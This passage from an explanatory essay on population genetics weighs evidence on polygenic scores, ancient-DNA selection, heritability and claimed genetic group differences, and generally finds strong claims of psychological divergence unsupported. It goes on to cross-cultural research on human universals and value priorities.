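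A much larger GWAS of schooling, *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment* (2022), agrees fairly well. It covered about three million people and produced a score that explains 12 to 16% of the variation in schooling. But only about half of the score's association with schooling remained after the researchers accounted for the parents' scores. Halving an association quarters the variation it explains, so the score would explain only about 3 or 4% through a person's own alleles.

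Family effects don't necessarily account for half of the change in the ancient scores too. If every weight were double its correct value, the score's standard deviation would also double, so the change measured in standard deviations would stay the same. The trend becomes unreliable only if some weights are more wrong than others. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* reports how closely the weights in standard GWAS match the effects of a person's own alleles, using 39,614 people with a parent or sibling in the data. The correlation was 0.74 for schooling and 0.49 for cognitive ability. The weights for cognitive ability may therefore be less trustworthy than those for schooling, even though associations with cognitive ability shrink less.

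Some effects that run through parents are real. If a whole population came to carry more alleles that lead parents to teach their children, childhood would change for everyone, and the children might do better whichever alleles they inherited. In *Gene-environment correlation*, a study of 5,151 British twins and their families, the home accounted for up to 34% of the schooling score's effect on achievement at school, almost entirely through differences between families. But the parents' contribution is hard to isolate because estimates of it also include the effects of mate choice and population structure, as *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* explains.

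Family studies need very large samples because they have less genetic variation to work with. A parent with two copies of the same allele contributes nothing to the comparison, because all the children inherit that allele from them. If the allele's effect differs between families, the result describes only the families in which the inherited allele varied. Veller et al. (2024) argue in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* that family studies are therefore harder to interpret than most people have recognised, though they expect the biases to be smaller than in a standard GWAS.

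### Using a score on people far away or long dead

Genetic scores are less accurate in people whose ancestry differs from that of the GWAS sample. In *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), Alicia Martin and colleagues tested scores for 17 traits. The scores, derived mainly from Europeans, were about half as accurate in people of East Asian ancestry as in people of European ancestry, and less than a quarter as accurate in people of African ancestry.

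Yi Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, found that a score's estimated accuracy in a Los Angeles biobank fell steadily with a person's genetic distance from the GWAS sample, with no sudden drop between continents. The correlation between accuracy and distance averaged −0.95 across 84 traits. Distance is less informative about the actual error in one person's prediction. Joyce Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, reported that measures of social and economic circumstances explained these errors about as well as genetic distance did.

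Accuracy declines partly because most alleles in a score are only markers for nearby alleles that have the real effect, and the two may occur together less often in another population. Recombination also gradually separates them over time. Migration changes which alleles occur together too, and the population of Britain before the Bronze Age was very different from the one in UK Biobank. Some alleles that mattered then may have since disappeared, so a GWAS of living people could not find them. According to *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics*, nobody knew how much accuracy scores lose in ancient people who were partly the ancestors of the GWAS sample.

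Height is one of the few traits for which researchers can check genetic scores against ancient people's bodies, because skeletons survive. The same review describes a test in which a height score explained 6.8% of the variation in the length of ancient thigh bones. That is about a quarter of the score's accuracy today, a drop the researchers attributed to the poor quality of the ancient DNA. Marciniak and colleagues found that early farmers were shorter than their scores predicted, which they attributed to worse food or more disease. Even if the score had perfectly reflected the farmers' genes, it could still have predicted the wrong height. Scores for schooling or intelligence tests can't be checked this way, because no physical remains record those traits.

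### Schooling before there were schools

There were no schools in West Eurasia 8,000 years ago, so alleles that are now associated with more education must have spread then because they had some other effect, or because they were inherited along with nearby alleles that did. For example, a child who finds it easy to sit still may stay in school longer today, but the same temperament could have been useful, harmful or irrelevant among herders.

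An association can also depend on how other people respond to a trait. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that refused to send red-haired children to school. A GWAS there would find that alleles for red hair reduce schooling, which would be true in a sense, but the same alleles would have no such effect in a society without the rule.

Many alleles also affect several traits, and the overlap between schooling and body fat made it hard to tell which one selection had acted on. This overlap looks much smaller in comparisons within families. In Howe and colleagues' ordinary GWAS, the genetic correlation between schooling and body mass index was −0.32, but among siblings it was −0.05. The correlation between schooling and smoking fell from −0.41 to −0.14. The family estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the overlap comes from mate choice, ancestry and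 family background. If so, selection against body fat could have raised the schooling score through alleles that don't affect schooling.

### Iceland in the twentieth century

Iceland is the best place to see a score and a trait change at the same time. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues calculated the schooling score for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They found the fall of about 0.1 standard deviations per century that Reich cited. The average fell because people with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. The score captured only part of the genetic influence on schooling, so they thought the whole genetic component might be falling two or three times as fast.

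Yet Icelanders born in 1990 spent far longer in school than those born in 1910, because the country had become richer and had built schools and universities. These changes had a much larger effect than the slight genetic change in the other direction, so an estimate based only on DNA would have wrongly indicated that schooling was in decline.

Kong and his colleagues found that people with higher scores had fewer children even when compared with people who had the same amount of schooling, so schooling does not fully explain the effect. Some of the alleles counted in the scores may influence when people want children, or how carefully they plan, whether or not they stay in school.

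### Single genes that seemed to explain the mind

Studying a single gene with a known function in the brain would avoid many of these problems, because it wouldn't require adding up thousands of uncertain weights. Many researchers looked for such genes before large GWAS were possible, but the evidence for the most famous candidates has turned out to be weak.

*Microcephalin* and *ASPM* seemed the most promising candidates. Severe mutations in either gene cause microcephaly, an abnormally small brain. In 2005 the geneticist Bruce Lahn and his colleagues reported that a common variant of each gene had spread under selection. They dated the *microcephalin* variant to about 37,000 years ago and the *ASPM* variant to only about 5,800 years ago. In a comment on the *ASPM* paper, Fuli Yu and colleagues (2007) compared *ASPM* with many other genes and found nothing unusual about its pattern of variation.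 A team that included Lahn then tested 2,393 people and found no consistent link between the supposedly favoured variants and IQ (Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues, 2007, *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence*).

People with a faulty copy of *FOXP2* have severe difficulty with speech. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that the gene had gone through a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years, and many accounts of the origin of language repeated the claim. But Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, found that the result depended on who was in the small original sample. Even a completed sweep would have given everyone the same version, which would fit Yudkowsky's view better than Cochran and Harpending's.

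Later studies weakened both the claim that *DRD4*, a dopamine receptor gene, influences novelty-seeking and the claim that selection favoured one version of it. Marcus Munafò and colleagues (2008) combined the existing studies and found no association between novelty-seeking and the gene's best-known variant, a short stretch of DNA that repeats a different number of times in different people. Naka and colleagues (2011) re-examined the seven-repeat version, which selection had supposedly favoured, and found no evidence of strong recent positive selection for it.

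Researchers studied the serotonin transporter gene even more. Hundreds of studies followed a 2003 report by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues that people with a short version of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (Richard Border and colleagues, 2019) tested 18 popular candidate genes, including this one, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

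Most of the early studies were too small. A study needs about 16,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an allele that explains 0.05% of the variation in a personality trait, which would be a large effect for a common allele. With 300 people, the chance is about 7%, barely more than the 5% chance of a positive result when the allele has no effect. Positive results from studies that small were therefore very weak evidence. This is a strong reason to distrust any claim that one common allele explains a difference in temperament, but it doesn't count against polygenic effects, which those studies were too small to detect.

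### What survives the checks

Defenders of the ancient DNA results can fairly reply that they have learned from the height case. Unlike the trend in genetic scores for height, the trend in scores for schooling remained after correcting for ancestry. It also remained when the scores were calculated with East Asian weights, and population structure is very unlikely to have produced the same error in both settings.

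This seems a good answer to the objection that the trend in schooling is another mistake like the one about height, but it answers the other objections less completely. Parents influence their children in East Asia too, and educated people there also tend to choose educated partners. If these patterns link the same alleles to schooling on both continents, a score could replicate even though some of its alleles have no effect on a person's own education.

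Family-based weights are the better test of that possibility, but they gave only weak evidence that the schooling score rose. Akbari and colleagues also tested a score for the alleles that parents had but did not pass on, which can affect a child only through the parents or reflect the family's background. Two of the three tests found nothing significant, with p-values above 0.9, but the third gave 0.009, so the result is hard to interpret. Larger family studies should settle whether the trend comes mainly from alleles that act on the people who carry them.

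If they confirm it, selection favoured alleles that now help people stay in school, and it is reasonable to suspect that some of those alleles also affected behaviour in the past. But a Bronze Age villager with more of them might have planned further ahead, had children later or merely had better health, and the score would be the same in each case.

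## Have populations grown psychologically apart for genetic reasons?

A change within one region is not the same thing as a difference between regions. Akbari and colleagues estimated that the genetic score for schooling rose in West Eurasia over ten thousand years, but all their ancient DNA came from there. If selection raised the score by the same amount in East Asia and Africa, it created no gap between them. For two populations, A and B, the difference between their averages today is

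$$D_{\text{today}} = D_{\text{start}} + \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

where $D_{\text{start}}$ is the difference when they separated and $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes since then. If a trait rose by 0.7 standard deviations in both populations, the difference between them is the same as before. If it rose by 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B, A has gained 0.2 on B. If it rose by 0.9 in B, A has lost ground despite its own rise. Akbari and colleagues estimated the part of $\Delta_A$ that selection caused, for one A.

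Quillette's *Selective Pressure, Selective Silence* (2026), an opinion piece about the study, reasonably argues that selection in different environments makes regional divergence possible. But it then claims that psychological and cognitive traits "vary by population history", which a record of change in one region can't show.

### Did selection push the same way elsewhere?

The same Harvard laboratory has since applied its method to East Asia and its neighbours. Barton, Rohland and colleagues tested about seven million variants in 1,862 ancient people from the last ten thousand years, and reported the results in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They found 40 clear signals of selection, mostly on immune, heart and metabolic traits, as in West Eurasia. The West Eurasian study, which was much larger, found 479, and Hawks uses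 the comparison to illustrate how much sample size matters.

Barton and colleagues report that selection in the two regions was highly correlated, both for individual alleles and for complex traits. They attribute this to similar changes in how people lived after food production began at each end of Eurasia. If the result also holds for psychological traits, much of the change in the western scores probably happened in the east too, and so would not add to the difference between the regions. But a high correlation does not mean that the changes were equally large. If every trait changed twice as much in the west as in the east, the correlation would be perfect and the regions would still have moved apart.

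Skin colour was an exception. West Eurasians became lighter in the last 10,000 years, whereas most of the lightening in East Asia had happened earlier. So recent selection that differs between two populations can also make them more alike.

*Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026), another preprint, compared more regions with a different method. It used data from 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas to look for alleles whose frequencies differed from those expected from each population's mix of ancestors. It found 24 signals of selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. The test had the least power in Africa, so selection may have been just as common there. Even in Europe, it would detect an allele with a 2% advantage only about half the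 time.

Two of the signals, near a gene for alcohol metabolism and a gene for processing fats from plants, were strong in both Europe and East Asia. Twelve others were strong in one region and showed weaker evidence in at least one other. Colbran and colleagues also found that the 215 variants with the best evidence of selection in Europe had unusually strong results in East Asia, South Asia and the Americas. They found no such excess in Africa.

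This suggests that selection often acted on the same places in the genome, but the comparison ignores the direction of selection. An allele favoured in Europe and opposed in East Asia would count as shared. Some of the overlap is also spurious. A gene for lighter skin seemed to be under selection in South Asia as well as Europe, but Colbran and colleagues think this reflects recent common ancestry that their model did not fully capture.

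They also tested 33 complex traits, using GWAS results from Europeans to study selection everywhere except Europe. The clearest result was stabilising selection on women's waist–hip ratio, which seems to have kept population averages from drifting apart. They found evidence of directional selection on rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease. None of the significant results they report is for a psychological trait.

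The largest gap in this evidence is in Africa, because DNA survives badly in hot climates. Hawks's 2007 study of living people found many apparent cases of selection there, somewhat earlier than elsewhere. Until researchers recover much more ancient DNA from Africa, claims about how African and Eurasian populations diverged will rest mainly on the genomes of living people, which are a poor record of when and why allele frequencies changed.

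Migration can create or remove a genetic difference between populations without any recent selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to different amounts of steppe ancestry, and reports that risk alleles for mood-related traits are more common in DNA inherited from early farmers. Both results use genetic scores from UK Biobank, so errors from population structure could affect them. Ancient differences don't simply persist, because most Europeans today descend from hunter-gatherers, farmers and steppe herders. The genetic differences that separated those groups are now found mostly among people within the same population.

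### How much genetic variation lies between populations?

The 85% figure that Cochran and Harpending tried to answer with dog breeds comes from a 1972 study by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. He compared 17 genes, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins, across populations that he sorted into seven conventional races. About 85% of the variation was within populations, 8% was between populations of the same race, and 6% was between races.

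Suppose an allele has a frequency of 60% in one population and 40% in another of equal size. Its variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in the combined population and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ within each, so 4% of the variance lies between them. Someone who knew only whether a person had inherited this allele could guess that person's population with little more accuracy than chance.

The statistician A. W. F. Edwards objected in 2003 that this is true of one gene but not of many together. With 100 independent genes like this one, each person has 200 gene copies. People in the first population have an average of 120 copies of the alleles that are more common there, and people in the second have an average of 80 copies of those same alleles, with a standard deviation of about 7 in each population. Sorting people by whether they have more than 100 of these alleles would put only about one in 500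 in the wrong population, even though 96% of the variation in each gene is within populations.

Edwards was right about classification, but Lewontin could also be right. *Diversity and its causes*, a study of Lewontin's views on race and biological determinism, argues that Edwards missed Lewontin's target, the old belief that a few racial traits indicated large differences across the whole genome. It also argues that a partial match between old racial categories and continental origin does not justify those categories.

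Neither result shows whether the populations differ in a trait such as boldness. To classify people, a geneticist counts each allele as evidence for the population where it is more common, regardless of how it affects the trait. If 50 of the 100 alleles that are more common in the first population make people bolder and the other 50 make them equally less bold, the two populations have the same average boldness, even though the geneticist can still tell them apart almost perfectly.

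*Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of populations 1,000 generations after they split. Differences in allele frequency accounted for an average of 4.8% of the total genetic variance in traits not under selection, and 10.7% in traits that selection pushed apart. This share did not correlate with the difference between the two populations' trait averages. Under stabilising selection, allele frequencies still diverged, but their effects on the trait cancelled out and the averages stayed close.

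Lewontin's small percentages can't rule out a difference in averages either. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* explains that, in simple models, the share of variance that lies between populations should be about the same for a trait not under selection as for single genes. If 6% of the variance lies between two groups of equal size, their averages are about half a standard deviation apart. But a given trait may not show a gap of that size. Drift can raise either group's average above the other's or leave the two close together, stabilising selection tends to keep them similar, and different selection pressures can separate them further. Researchers would have to know which of these happened to the trait in question.

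### Why heritability cannot explain a gap

In 1970 Lewontin asked readers to imagine two handfuls of seed from the same bag of genetically varied corn. One handful grows in rich soil and the other in poor soil. The soil within each plot is uniform, so the differences in height within a plot are all genetic, and heritability there is 100%. But the plants in the rich soil are taller on average entirely because of the soil.

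Populations can differ in a highly heritable trait for environmental reasons. Height is about 80% heritable in many populations, yet young South Koreans are several centimetres taller on average than young North Koreans. The two populations separated only in the 1940s, far too recently for selection to explain the gap, but differences in food and childhood disease can explain it.

In general, the difference between two averages has a genetic part $G$ and an environmental part $E$:

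$$D = G + E$$

If the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, $G$ could be 0.2 and $E$ zero, or the reverse. $G$ could also be −0.3 and $E$ 0.5, in which case the group with the higher average has the less favourable genes. A heritability of 50% within both groups is compatible with all of these. In Iceland, the average genetic score for schooling fell during the twentieth century while people spent far longer in school, so genetic and observed changes can have opposite signs.

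Joshua Schraiber and Michael Edge made the argument mathematically in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups* (2024). Some behaviour geneticists had tried to calculate a "between-group heritability" from the heritability within groups, but their formula also requires a figure for how genetically similar members of the same group are for the trait, compared with people in general. Heritability doesn't provide that figure, and knowing it would already answer most of the question. Schraiber and Edge found the same problem in two other families of methods, including some that use differences in ancestry within mixed populations.

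High heritability shows that a genetic gap between groups is possible, because a trait with no genetic variation could not have diverged through changes in the frequency of existing alleles. But it doesn't show how the relevant alleles and environments are distributed between the groups. This limits the support for the common reply that high heritability makes a genetic explanation more plausible.

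Researchers can test whether two groups of plants differ genetically by growing both in the same conditions. Kleman and colleagues note that doing this with people would be neither practical nor ethical, so researchers use indirect methods. One is to check whether a trait in people of mixed ancestry varies with how much of their ancestry comes from each source. In one study of African Americans, 30 diseases correlated significantly with genetic ancestry, and 28 of them were more common in people with more African ancestry. Kleman and colleagues think genes are unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, since there is little evidence that some populations carry more harmful alleles overall. Racism, poverty and access to healthcare also vary with ancestry.

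The other substitute is to compare polygenic scores. These lose accuracy with genetic distance from the population they were developed in, and their averages can differ between populations even when the genetics underlying the trait do not. Researchers have tried to fix this by adjusting scores for ancestry, but that can also hide real genetic differences. The standard adjustment removes all group differences in the score for skin colour, a trait that does differ for genetic reasons. Undark (2025) reports that geneticists are largely sceptical of attempts to find a genetic basis for group differences in intelligence, because current tools cannot show what part of those differences, if any, is genetic.

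### Ashkenazi Jews and the moneylending hypothesis

Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending made the most detailed claim of this kind in *Natural History of Ashkenazi Intelligence* (2006). They argued that Jews in medieval northern Europe worked mainly in finance, trade and management, that success in these jobs depended on verbal and mathematical ability, and that successful families raised more children. Since few outsiders married in, alleles that favored these abilities would have stayed in the community. They put the average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews at 112 to 115, although others have given lower figures.

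Selection could have worked that fast. If the parents in each generation averaged one IQ point more than their whole generation, and heritability was 0.8, the average would rise by 16 points in 20 generations, or by eight if heritability was 0.4. But nobody has measured how ability affected family size in medieval Jewish communities, so the one-point difference is an assumption.

Cochran and his colleagues drew their genetic evidence from inherited diseases that are unusually common in Ashkenazi Jews, such as Tay–Sachs and Gaucher disease. Several of these diseases affect how cells break down the same group of fats. They proposed that one copy of a disease-causing allele raises intelligence while two copies cause the disease, much as one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria. They noted that about 15% of 255 working-age Gaucher patients at a Jerusalem clinic were scientists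 or engineers, compared with 1.35% of Israel's working-age population.

That comparison is weak. Many people with the mild form of Gaucher disease never receive a diagnosis, and educated people may be more likely to get one. The patients also have two faulty copies of the gene, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about people with one. A better test, suggested in the paper, would compare carriers with siblings who are not carriers.

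The hypothesis also depended on the Ashkenazi population never having gone through a severe bottleneck, because drift alone can make harmful alleles common in a very small population. Montgomery Slatkin had already shown in 2004 that a bottleneck could account for the frequencies of these disease alleles. In 2014, Shai Carmi and colleagues sequenced 128 Ashkenazi genomes and estimated that the population had gone through a bottleneck of about 350 people in the Middle Ages. DNA from a fourteenth-century Jewish cemetery in Erfurt, Germany, has since supported this. It contained some of the same disease alleles and showed that the bottleneck had happened before the people buried there lived.

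Even if the disease alleles did raise intelligence, they could explain little of the proposed genetic advantage. Roughly one Ashkenazi Jew in eight carries an allele for one of the four main fat-storage diseases. If each carrier gained five IQ points, the group's average would rise by about 0.6 points. The rest would have to come from many ordinary alleles, for which the paper had no data.

There are also good cultural explanations. Judaism made it a father's duty to have his sons taught to read, many centuries before most neighbouring peoples taught theirs. Literacy would have helped later generations of Jews in urban trades. Selection on ability could still have happened alongside the bottleneck, but the bottleneck removes the main genetic evidence for it, so the case for selection is now conjecture.

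### Prudent English merchants

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark asked why the Industrial Revolution began in England. He found from wills of the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were not enough high positions for all the rich men's children, so many moved down the social scale. Clark thought they spread habits such as thrift, patience and hard work through the population, by upbringing and perhaps also by genes.

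Suppose the richer half of the population had twice as many surviving children as the poorer half, and the correlation between patience and wealth was 0.2. The richer half would be 0.16 standard deviations above average in patience and the poorer half 0.16 below. Weighted by their number of children, parents would be 0.053 above average. With a heritability of 40%, patience would rise by 0.021 per generation, or 0.43 standard deviations in the 20 generations before 1800. If the correlation was 0.05, the rise would be only 0.11 standard deviations.

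Clark's demographic evidence makes genetic change possible, but the size of that change depends on a correlation that nobody measured in 1600. Much wealth was inherited land, which a man could own without being unusually patient. The economist Samuel Bowles, reviewing Clark's book in *Science*, objected that children resemble their parents only weakly in traits of this kind. Ancient DNA also gives Clark little support. Akbari and colleagues found almost no trend in the scores for schooling and income over the last 2,000 years, although a trend limited to England might not show up in an average for all of West Eurasia.

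Clark's explanation of why England industrialised before China also requires selection to have been weaker in China. He argued that the rich there had a smaller advantage in family size, but the evidence covers mainly elite families. His finding about English wills is solid, but the genetic explanation is speculative, and he left open in the book how much of the change was cultural.

### Executions and the decline of violence

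Peter Frost and Harpending (2015), in *Western Europe, State Formation, and Genetic Pacification*, suggested that Europeans became less violent partly because of selection against violent men. They estimated that by the late Middle Ages courts condemned 0.5% to 1% of men in each generation to death, and that perhaps as many offenders died at the scene of the crime or in prison. Homicide rates then fell steeply. England's fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year to about one.

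A generous version of their case assumes that the dead were exactly the most violent 2% of men and that none had fathered children. Since the courts rarely killed women, selection would be about as strong as in the earlier example of a state that kills the most aggressive 1% of each generation. With the same heritability of 40%, violence would fall by about 0.21 standard deviations from the fourteenth century to the twentieth.

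If the 1% of people most prone to violence had once been killers, a shift of that size would reduce the share of killers to about 0.56%. That is a 44% fall, while homicide actually fell by around 95%. The real effect of the courts must have been smaller than this estimate, because many medieval killers fled or were acquitted, courts hanged many men for theft, and some of the hanged already had children.

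Culture and policing can reduce violence far more quickly than genetic selection can. New York City had more than 2,200 murders in 1990 and fewer than 300 in 2017. No genetic change could have caused that within one generation, so a large fall in homicide alone is not evidence of selection. Frost and Harpending had no DNA evidence that alleles related to violence had become rarer. They also did not show that states elsewhere removed fewer violent men, which they would need to do to explain a difference between populations. Their proposal is conjecture too, although a small genetic contribution remains possible.

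### How large would a meaningful difference be?

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about what the generous calculation for executions gives, is a useful size to consider. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by 92%. If the groups are equally large, only about 1% of the total variance lies between them. Larger gaps look like this:

| Gap between averages | Overlap | Variance between groups | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above one of the lower | Share of the higher group more than 2 standard deviations above the lower group's average |
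|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% | 56% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 64% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 20% | 76% | 15.9% |

A gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups' averages would be nearly useless for judging an individual, but it would matter to someone counting extreme cases. In the lower group, 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above their own average. People above that cutoff would be about 1.6 times as common in the higher group.

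Very weak selection could produce such a gap. Over 300 generations, the two groups' rates of change would need to differ by less than 0.0007 standard deviations per generation. Nobody could observe so small a difference in a living population, so neither the absence of an obvious reason for divergence nor a plausible story about farmers or merchants is good evidence of whether the groups diverged.

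Researchers could detect a measured gap of 0.2 with about 400 people from each group, if the test worked equally well in both. But even surveying a million people would not show whether genes caused the gap.

### David Reich and his critics

In March 2018 Reich wrote an essay for the *New York Times* that drew on his book *Who We Are and How We Got Here*. He accepted that race is a social category, but argued that average genetic differences between populations are real and that scientists should stop implying that they must be trivial. He expected genetic influences on behaviour and cognition to differ between populations, because allele frequencies almost always do. He feared that if scientists refused to discuss the possibility, racists would do so instead. He also thought that current beliefs about such differences were probably wrong, and that any differences would not justify unequal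 treatment.

A week later, 67 scholars from the natural and social sciences, medicine, law and the humanities published an open letter on BuzzFeed News. They agreed that people vary genetically but said that the variation does not follow racial lines. Sickle-cell disease, for example, is associated with ancestry from places where malaria was common rather than with being black. They added that a large enough study would find alleles that differ in frequency between fans of two rival baseball teams, but that this would not make the fans two races.

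The letter is a good argument against using "race" as a genetic category. It is less effective against Reich's main point, since one could ask about average differences between populations without mentioning race. Kleman and colleagues reply more directly to the argument that, because traits are heritable and allele frequencies differ between populations, the genetic influences on those traits must differ as well. Their simulations show that different frequencies needn't produce different averages. Exact equality would still be surprising, given thousands of alleles, but the difference could be far too small to matter.

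Reich also wrote his essay when the evidence for selection on polygenic traits looked stronger than it was. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* points out that the essay came before the 2019 reanalyses, which traced nearly all the apparent selection on height and related traits, including head circumference, to population structure.

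In 2026 he has much better evidence of selection, but is still careful about what it means for differences between populations. He told Dwarkesh that the amount of selection in different populations is an empirical question. The Debrief quotes him asking to what extent East Asia, East Africa and the Americas will show patterns like those in West Eurasia.

He was firmer about shared abilities. Some hunter-gatherer peoples in southern and Central Africa have much ancestry from lineages that separated from those of other humans at least 200,000 years ago, and he said that people from all these groups can go to college and do everything else that others do. He knows of no evidence that any group lacks a key mutation that others have. In 2016, he and his colleagues searched for a mutation that spread to nearly everyone between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, when art and new tools were becoming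 more common, and found no sign of one. Farming is further evidence of shared abilities, because people invented it independently in several parts of the world, tens of thousands of years after their ancestors separated.

Reich's 2026 remarks are compatible with his 2018 essay. The same abilities can be found in every population even if averages differ slightly, just as every population has people of all heights. Since 2018, the evidence for selection within one region has become much stronger, but there is still no direct evidence of a psychological gap between regions.

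### What can be inferred now

There is strong evidence against the claim that some population has a fundamentally different kind of mind, and none for it. No known population lacks a complex emotion or mental faculty that others have, as expected from the argument from recombination. Peoples who separated long ago learn one another's languages and trades. Researchers have also found no common allele with a large effect on temperament.

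Small genetic differences in psychological averages almost certainly exist in the trivial sense that two averages across thousands of alleles are never exactly equal. Nobody has shown or ruled out a genetic difference of even 0.2 standard deviations in a psychological trait between large populations. The evidence for shared selection makes divergence somewhat less likely than the West Eurasian results might suggest, but that evidence comes mainly from Eurasia and mostly concerns disease and diet.

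If such genetic differences exist, their direction is also unknown. The measured gap between two populations doesn't show it, because the environmental part of the gap may be larger than the genetic part and point the other way. The genetic part can also be larger than the measured gap. For example, if the genetic part is −0.3 and the environmental part is 0.5, the measured gap is only 0.2. Using current differences in test results, crime or income as a rough guide to genetic differences assumes, without proof, that the two roughly match.

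Large family studies in Africa, Asia and the Americas could estimate what alleles do in the people who carry them, and detailed genome sequences could distinguish the alleles that have effects from their neighbours. Comparing population averages would then be less prone to error, but it would still require assumptions about how the alleles act in different environments.

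## How much do human values differ, and how much of that is genetic?

Researchers can compare people's values without DNA data, and they have done so in far more societies than geneticists have sampled. They find more agreement when the questions are more general. For example, people almost everywhere approve of loyalty to relatives, but they differ a great deal over whether someone should lie to the police to protect a brother.

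### What all peoples have in common

The anthropologist Donald Brown made the best-known list of what human societies share. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) defines a universal as a feature of culture, society, language, behaviour or mind found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, so far as anyone has examined the record. His list, which he compiled in 1989 from ethnographers' reports, includes envy, hospitality, etiquette, mourning, food taboos and a sense of right and wrong. Most entries are "surface" universals, meaning behaviour and speech that an ethnographer could observe (headnote to *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, 1991). Brown left out traits that most but not all cultures have.

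One well-documented exception would remove an item from the list, so the survival of hundreds of items is some evidence that they are universal. But nobody has searched for every item in every society, and ethnographers can miss things or see what they expect. The items are also very general. Every people has food taboos, but Hindus who avoid beef and Muslims who avoid pork have different ones. A universal also doesn't have to be innate. In *Human universals and their implications*, Brown (2000) accepts that some universals spread from one people to another long ago, and that others come from experiences everyone has.

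Facial expressions were long the standard example of a psychological universal. In the late 1960s Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen told short stories to the Fore, a people of New Guinea with little outside contact, and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. One story was about a man whose child had died. The Fore mostly chose the faces that Americans would have chosen, although they confused fear with surprise.

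Critics replied that picking from two or three photographs makes agreement too easy. When Maria Gendron and colleagues (2014) let Himba herders in Namibia sort photographs into piles of their own choosing, the piles only partly matched the expected emotions. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) found that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea, tended to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear. In a large review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) added that people often feel angry without scowling, and scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

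Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a different method to argue that facial expressions are substantially universal. They used a neural network to find 16 expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and checked which ones appeared in settings such as weddings, sports matches and firework displays. About 70% of the links between expression and setting held across 12 world regions. However, the network was trained on labels from English-speaking raters in India, so it may have applied that group's reading of faces to everyone. The evidence seems to favour shared tendencies that local custom modifies. In any case, two peoples can both feel anger even if they show it differently.

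Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) think of morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, fair division of disputed goods, and respect for other people's property. In ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, they found 962 moral judgements of such behaviour, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a sign of dominance.

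Seven behaviours in 60 societies make 420 combinations, so there was an average of only about 2.3 judgements for each, and none for some. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024) therefore used a computer to search accounts of 256 societies for words related to the seven behaviours. They found these words widespread across the world's regions. This method covers many more societies, but counting words about bravery doesn't show whether anyone was praising it.

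The near-unanimity across the 60 societies is impressive and probably not due to chance. But most of the passages concern one good at a time. A manager choosing between his nephew and the best applicant may approve of both helping family and being fair. Curry and his colleagues expected societies to rank the seven goods differently, but their method could not measure the ranking.

### How people rank values

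The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed surveys to measure how people's values differ. He proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise ten basic values: power, achievement, pleasure, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), tradition, conformity and security. In his first questionnaire, people rate more than 50 items, such as social justice or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In a later one, they read descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar each is to themselves. Researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each answer, so that someone who rates everything highly does not appear to care more about everything.

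Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared how people in more than 50 countries ranked values. Benevolence usually came at or near the top, and self-direction and universalism also ranked high. Power, tradition and stimulation were usually near the bottom.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, tested how much values differ between countries. They used data from Schwartz's first questionnaire, answered by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries; his later questionnaire, answered by representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries; and the World Value Survey, answered by 84,887 people in 62 countries. The three measure values differently, so an artefact of one should not appear in the others. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines a person's values. Conformity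 came closest to being a value on which people within a country agree but countries differ.

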